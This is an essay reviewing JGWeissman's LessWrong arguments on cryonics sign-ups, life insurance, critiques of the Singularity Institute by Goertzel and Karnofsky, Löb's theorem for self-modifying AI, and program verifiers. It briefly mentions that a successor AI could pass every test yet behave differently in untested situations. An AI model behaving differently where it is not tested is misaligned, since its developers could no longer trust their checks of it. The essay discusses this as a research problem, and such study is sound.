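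In August 2012, JGWeissman posted *How to get cryocrastinators to actually sign up for cryonics*. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. JGWeissman used "cryocrastinator" for someone who believes they should sign up but hasn't. At the party after CFAR's minicamp, JGWeissman asked a woman whether she knew what cryonics was, whether she thought it was a good idea, whether she had not yet signed up, and whether she wanted to. She said yes each time. JGWeissman then opened a form on a laptop for requesting a quote from the insurance agent Rudi Hoffman and told her to fill it in, which she did.

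JGWeissman did the same with one other person at the party, and had earlier tried it with a roomful of people who had brought their own laptops. JGWeissman concluded that the hard part was finding a cryocrastinator (someone who keeps putting off signing up for cryonics), and that an easy first step would then be enough to get that person to sign up.

This is weak evidence, because one conversation at a party can't show how often the method works, and nobody counted how many similar people would have filled in the form without it. The people involved also belonged to a circle where cryonics was unusually popular, and the woman's boyfriend had already signed up. Filling in the form also doesn't guarantee a policy. One reader in Britain filled it in after reading the post but didn't expect it to do any good there. JGWeissman knew that the later steps mattered and planned to ask Hoffman in December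 how many people had finished, but published early because of Kim Suozzi's illness. The account has no later post with the results.

Several commenters thought the questions themselves had persuaded people, like a salesperson's "yes ladder", a series of questions with easy yes answers meant to make the next yes more likely. JGWeissman replied, "I am not trying to trick people into signing up for cryonics", and pointed out that the seminar had worked without the questions. People there who weren't convinced about cryonics had no trouble declining the form. This fairly answers the charge of trickery, though being in a room full of people filling in a form also puts some pressure on you.

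Another commenter doubted that a yes to "is it a good idea?" means much, since people may mean only that it sounds good from the little they have looked into it. This objection is more damaging, because the method depends on identifying people who have already made up their minds. Asking for a quote is easy to undo, but someone who has only half decided may need more information rather than a form.

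One critic said that signing up for cryonics before 45 or 50 was probably a mistake, because you are unlikely to die before then, and if you do, whatever kills you will probably destroy much of your brain. Someone who looked up the causes of early death estimated that about half would leave cryonics possible. The critic thought that about 70% would rule it out, since preservation needs a day or two of warning. The commenter Alicorn argued against waiting because "By default, one does not sign up at all." She had chosen the same provider as Yudkowsky so that comparing providers wouldn't delay her.

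### The price of waiting

Most people pay for cryonics with life insurance, so the argument about age became one about premiums. JGWeissman used whole life insurance, which lasts until you die and lets you fix the premium while you are young and healthy. They argued that waiting makes the insurance harder to afford unless you invest the premiums you would have paid, and that nobody who waits does this. Term insurance is much cheaper but pays only if you die within a set period, and JGWeissman thought it was crazy to rely on it without a plan for paying once the term ended.

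Others replied that you could buy term insurance and invest the difference, which would probably cost a little less if you were disciplined. You would also have the money if you changed your mind about cryonics. JGWeissman objected to this plan in a comment elsewhere, arguing that markets are efficient enough that getting reliably good results from it would be "a lot of work if possible at all".

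The point about markets is a weak objection. In an efficient market it is hard to beat the average return, but you can easily get the average by buying a fund that holds everything. An insurer faces the same market and also has to cover its own costs. Their earlier point about people who wait is a stronger objection, and it applies here too, because a plan that needs decades of steady saving is a poor one for someone who hasn't managed to fill in a form.

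The same weakness affects whole life insurance. One commenter noted that people who stop paying and lose their cover subsidise those who keep paying, which makes starting early more worthwhile. JGWeissman agreed, "provided you think you are less likely than average to lapse". Someone who signed up only because they were handed a laptop at a party might not be less likely than average to lapse.

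## Defending Friendly AI research and the Singularity Institute

Like the cryonics that members of LessWrong were urged to pay for, the Singularity Institute's work was a long shot, but it was meant to benefit everyone rather than only those who paid. The institute sought donations, and two critics who had looked at it closely explained publicly why they weren't convinced.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the institute's director of research, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* in October 2010. In the version on the site of IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, the scary idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AI will very probably end the human race by accident. Goertzel reconstructed the argument for it himself. An AI whose design nobody has proved Friendly would probably improve itself very fast until it was far beyond human ability. Most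 possible designs have values too unlike human ones for the AI to keep people around, and it would probably end up with one of those designs. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

In May 2012, Karnofsky attacked the institute's remedy in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He put the probability of disaster above 90% even if the institute designed an AI, wrote a proof that it was Friendly, and got 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the proof. The proof might contain a mistake or correctly prove the wrong thing, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that showed up only after it had started changing things. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice at proving systems secure.

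Karnofsky preferred what he called a *tool*. Google Maps works out which route scores best and displays it, and you decide whether to drive there. An *agent* would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought a very capable AI could run as a tool, and that it might help so much to work out how to make an agent safe that all earlier work on Friendliness would be pointless. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't yet answered clearly in writing.

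Some copies of both threads omit the commenters' names, so it is hard to tell whether JGWeissman answered either critic. JGWeissman's best preserved comments on the subject, from around 2013, discuss what proof can do for an AI that builds other AIs. This is relevant to Karnofsky's criticism because Yudkowsky denied in his reply that a proof was supposed to guarantee safety. He wanted proofs that an AI's goals would survive when it rewrote itself. He thought an AI might still go wrong with such a proof but would certainly go wrong without one.

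### Löb's theorem and an AI that builds its successor

An AI might be designed to act only when it can prove, in some formal system S, that the action will achieve its goal. Suppose it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The parent can't foresee everything the successor will do, or there would be little point in building it. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in S that each of its actions will work. To approve the successor, the parent has to infer "this works" from "there is a proof in S that this works".

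That step looks trivial, but Löb's theorem blocks it. According to the theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that S can already prove outright. The argument is short:

1. Write a sentence L that means "if S can prove L, then P". The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose S can prove L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that it has proved L. Put the two together and S can prove P. So if S can prove L, it can prove P, and S can prove this fact about itself.
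3. Now assume that S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true". Together with step 2, this lets S prove "if S can prove L, then P".
4. But that sentence is L. So S can prove L, and by step 2 it can prove P.

JGWeissman summed up the obstacle by saying that a system must be inconsistent if it can prove that whatever it proves is true. For example, if a system can prove that 0 = 1 follows from its having a proof of "0 = 1", then it can also prove that 0 = 1.

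A partial solution is to give the parent an extra axiom stating that S is trustworthy, so that it can approve a successor that reasons in plain S. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't approve another AI like itself. A parent with ten such axioms, each stating that S plus the axioms below it is trustworthy, can start a line of ten generations, each with one axiom fewer than the last. Karnofsky had suggested using a tool in a process of self-improvement that would end after a set number of rounds. That process could in principle use such axioms, but an AI meant to keep improving indefinitely would run out of them.

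In a thread after the argument with Armstrong about measure, JGWeissman objected to the explanation by another commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, that the parent can already prove whatever it wants its successor to prove and so isn't building anything more powerful. JGWeissman answered that being able to prove things is different from finding useful things to prove. One mathematician can be a thousand times quicker than another who accepts the same axioms.

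This is true, but it doesn't help the parent much. The four steps above turn a proof that S is trustworthy about P into a proof of P. A parent that found the first proof would have done nearly all the work of finding the second, so a quicker successor would save it little. The parent could instead let the successor search for proofs and then check each one, which is usually much easier than finding it. But then the successor is only an adviser, rather like Karnofsky's tool, and can act no faster than the parent can check.

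Qiaochu_Yuan, passing on an explanation from Yudkowsky, agreed that the simple model ignored the search for proofs. They also made a better point, that the AI can act on the particular proof it has just found without trusting its own reasoning in general. It needs that general trust only when it builds a descendant whose proofs it hasn't seen.

### A checker that can give up

The longest exchange on the subject is older and began with the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can get this right in every case. Steinhardt, JGWeissman's opponent in the later argument about horse races, had pointed out that program checkers can avoid this limit if they may answer "I don't know". JGWeissman thought this a good approach to the halting problem but doubted that it would also work for Löb's theorem.

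The AI that runs into Löb's theorem has to produce proofs about almost anything. JGWeissman argued that a program checker looks for one specified property, and that its human programmer has already worked out the structure of the proof. The checker only fills in the details for each new program.

JGWeissman had written a verifier of this kind for .NET, Microsoft's platform for running software. A .NET program keeps values on a stack, and if an instruction needs a number but finds text there, the program throws a type exception, an error that normally stops it. JGWeissman's verifier looked for a proof that this would never happen, except where the programmer had explicitly asked for a conversion or an error. The standard .NET runtime includes a verifier for the same property and won't run code that fails the check unless it is marked as trusted.

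A checker like this can reject a safe program. Suppose one branch of a program puts a number on the stack, another puts text there, and the next instruction needs a number. If the program never takes the second branch, nothing will go wrong. But a checker that tracks only the types of the values, and not which branches will run, has to reject it. This is a small drawback, because the programmer can usually rewrite the code.

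The commenter V_V objected that complete type checking is impossible because of Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether programs halt to every non-trivial question about what programs do. If you add a type error after the last instruction of any program, the new program reaches the error only if the original program halts. A perfect type checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

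V_V was right about perfect checkers, but nobody in the exchange had proposed one. JGWeissman replied that the verifier showed only whether one proof strategy worked, and that the strategy covered "a huge space of useful, nicely structured programs". V_V accepted this after JGWeissman explained how the type errors arise, but added that a computer can always settle whether a program passes JGWeissman's rules, which weakens the example. Other verifiers, as Steinhardt had said, are used on questions that no computer can always settle, and stop without an answer when they fail. Those verifiers are closer to what an AI would need, so the limits of a simple type checker show little about the limits of checkers in general.

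Steinhardt made the same complaint, that real program analysis was more powerful than JGWeissman had in mind. He linked to a tool that replaces a hard question about a program with an easier approximation, written in a logic so simple that a computer can always answer it. You can also use a series of approximations that together are equivalent to the original question. In general the series must be infinite, because a finite one would solve the halting problem.

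Steinhardt also argued that Gödel's theorem is a "strictly stronger obstacle" than Löb's. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes a little arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Steinhardt reasoned that a complete system, one that leaves nothing undecided, could trust itself, so anyone who overcame Gödel's obstacle would also overcome Löb's. The halting problem is more or less Gödel's theorem restated for computers, and program checkers work well enough despite it.

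JGWeissman thought Steinhardt was probably right that overcoming Gödel's theorem would imply overcoming the other obstacle, but doubted that this was relevant. Program checkers "just cope" with Gödel's theorem, and coping with one obstacle doesn't imply coping with the other. This is the best reply in the exchange. Steinhardt's implication also never applies in practice, since Gödel's theorem means that no system an AI could use is both consistent and complete.

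Giving up is also a bigger problem when the question is about trust. If a type checker gives up on a strange program, you can write a less strange one. But if the parent AI gives up on every successor that reasons as it does, it has given up on the only case that mattered. Steinhardt came close to admitting this when he sketched a class of programs for which a computer could settle the halting problem, and said that it would let you verify any property that was not self-referential. Whether to trust proofs in S is a self-referential question for an AI that reasons in S.

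But JGWeissman was wrong about Gödel. They said that the true statements a system can't prove are very complicated and probably not important, and asked how Gödel's theorem could ever stop an AI from reaching its goals. One of those unprovable statements is that the system is consistent. This is Gödel's second theorem, and it also follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". A parent AI that can't rule out a proof of "0 = 1" can't rule out that its successor will prove that a disastrous plan is safe. So the two obstacles are more closely related than JGWeissman allowed. Steinhardt could have used this against them, but it wouldn't have saved his main argument, because a checker that outputs "I don't know" hasn't proved its own consistency either.

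### Self-trust and software proofs since 2013

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem formally in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and found only partial solutions. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, who had argued with JGWeissman about lying to a friend at cards, published *Logical Induction* with four colleagues. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without waiting for proofs, and improves them over time. It learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a very high probability, it gives the statement a high probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it is about proof, not high probability. But the method is far too slow to run on real problems, and trusting your own later beliefs doesn't by itself justify trusting a successor's actions.

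Researchers have made much more practical progress on proofs about ordinary software. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, they finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. AI systems can now write some proofs about software that a computer can check. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program won't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

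This undercuts part of JGWeissman's case, which assumed that a human programmer would have to supply the structure of the proof. An AI can now supply some of it, but that doesn't address the self-trust problem. When an AI writes a machine-checked proof, people can choose the property and a separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, and the checker doesn't have to prove that it is trustworthy. This is the arrangement in which the parent checks everything its successor finds. It works because the properties are easy to state, and Karnofsky's worry about proving the wrong thing applies again when the property is "good for humanity".

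The AI systems companies build also don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from helping to build their successors. Their developers rely mainly on tests, but a successor can pass every test and still behave differently in a situation nobody tested. Yudkowsky wanted proofs to rule out this kind of failure.

### What the workshops were for

Someone on the forum argued that a government or a large company was much more likely than MIRI to build the first very capable AI. They concluded it was worth warning the people who worked there about the dangers, and said MIRI wasn't doing this. JGWeissman replied that MIRI's research workshops brought in outside mathematicians and AI researchers, and so built a movement among the people likely to be involved.

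Another commenter answered that MIRI hadn't attracted many AI researchers, and asked why anyone should expect mathematicians to have much effect on how AI was built. JGWeissman didn't reply. The question was fair, because the workshops could work as JGWeissman described only if attendees, or people they knew, went on to build AI. Companies did go on to build the most capable systems, but their methods owe little to the mathematics of self-trust. The workshops look better as a way to do research than as a way to reach the people who build AI.

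MIRI later moved towards the critic's position. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and said it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

JGWeissman also defended CFAR for selling its workshops to people with no particular interest in doing good. The commenter brazil84 doubted that this fitted CFAR's aim of producing effective, rational do-gooders. JGWeissman answered that CFAR didn't have to make do-gooders "out of blank slates". It could give scholarships to people already trying to do good and make them better at it, while other participants paid the full fee. JGWeissman expected the paying participants to become more competent but not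 much more altruistic, and thought this was fine because their fees helped fund CFAR's other work.

brazil84 hadn't known that this was the strategy, but asked whether CFAR was also trying to turn its other customers into do-gooders, and saw a danger of mission creep if it was. On JGWeissman's account it didn't need to, so the objection mostly misses. A different kind of drift seems more likely, because an organisation that lives on fees has a reason to teach whatever its paying customers enjoy. JGWeissman pointed to CFAR's refunds and to the donations it sought from former participants as signs that people could pay what they thought the workshop was worth. Those are reasonable tests of whether customers were satisfied, but a donor would also want to know whether the people on scholarships went on to do more good.
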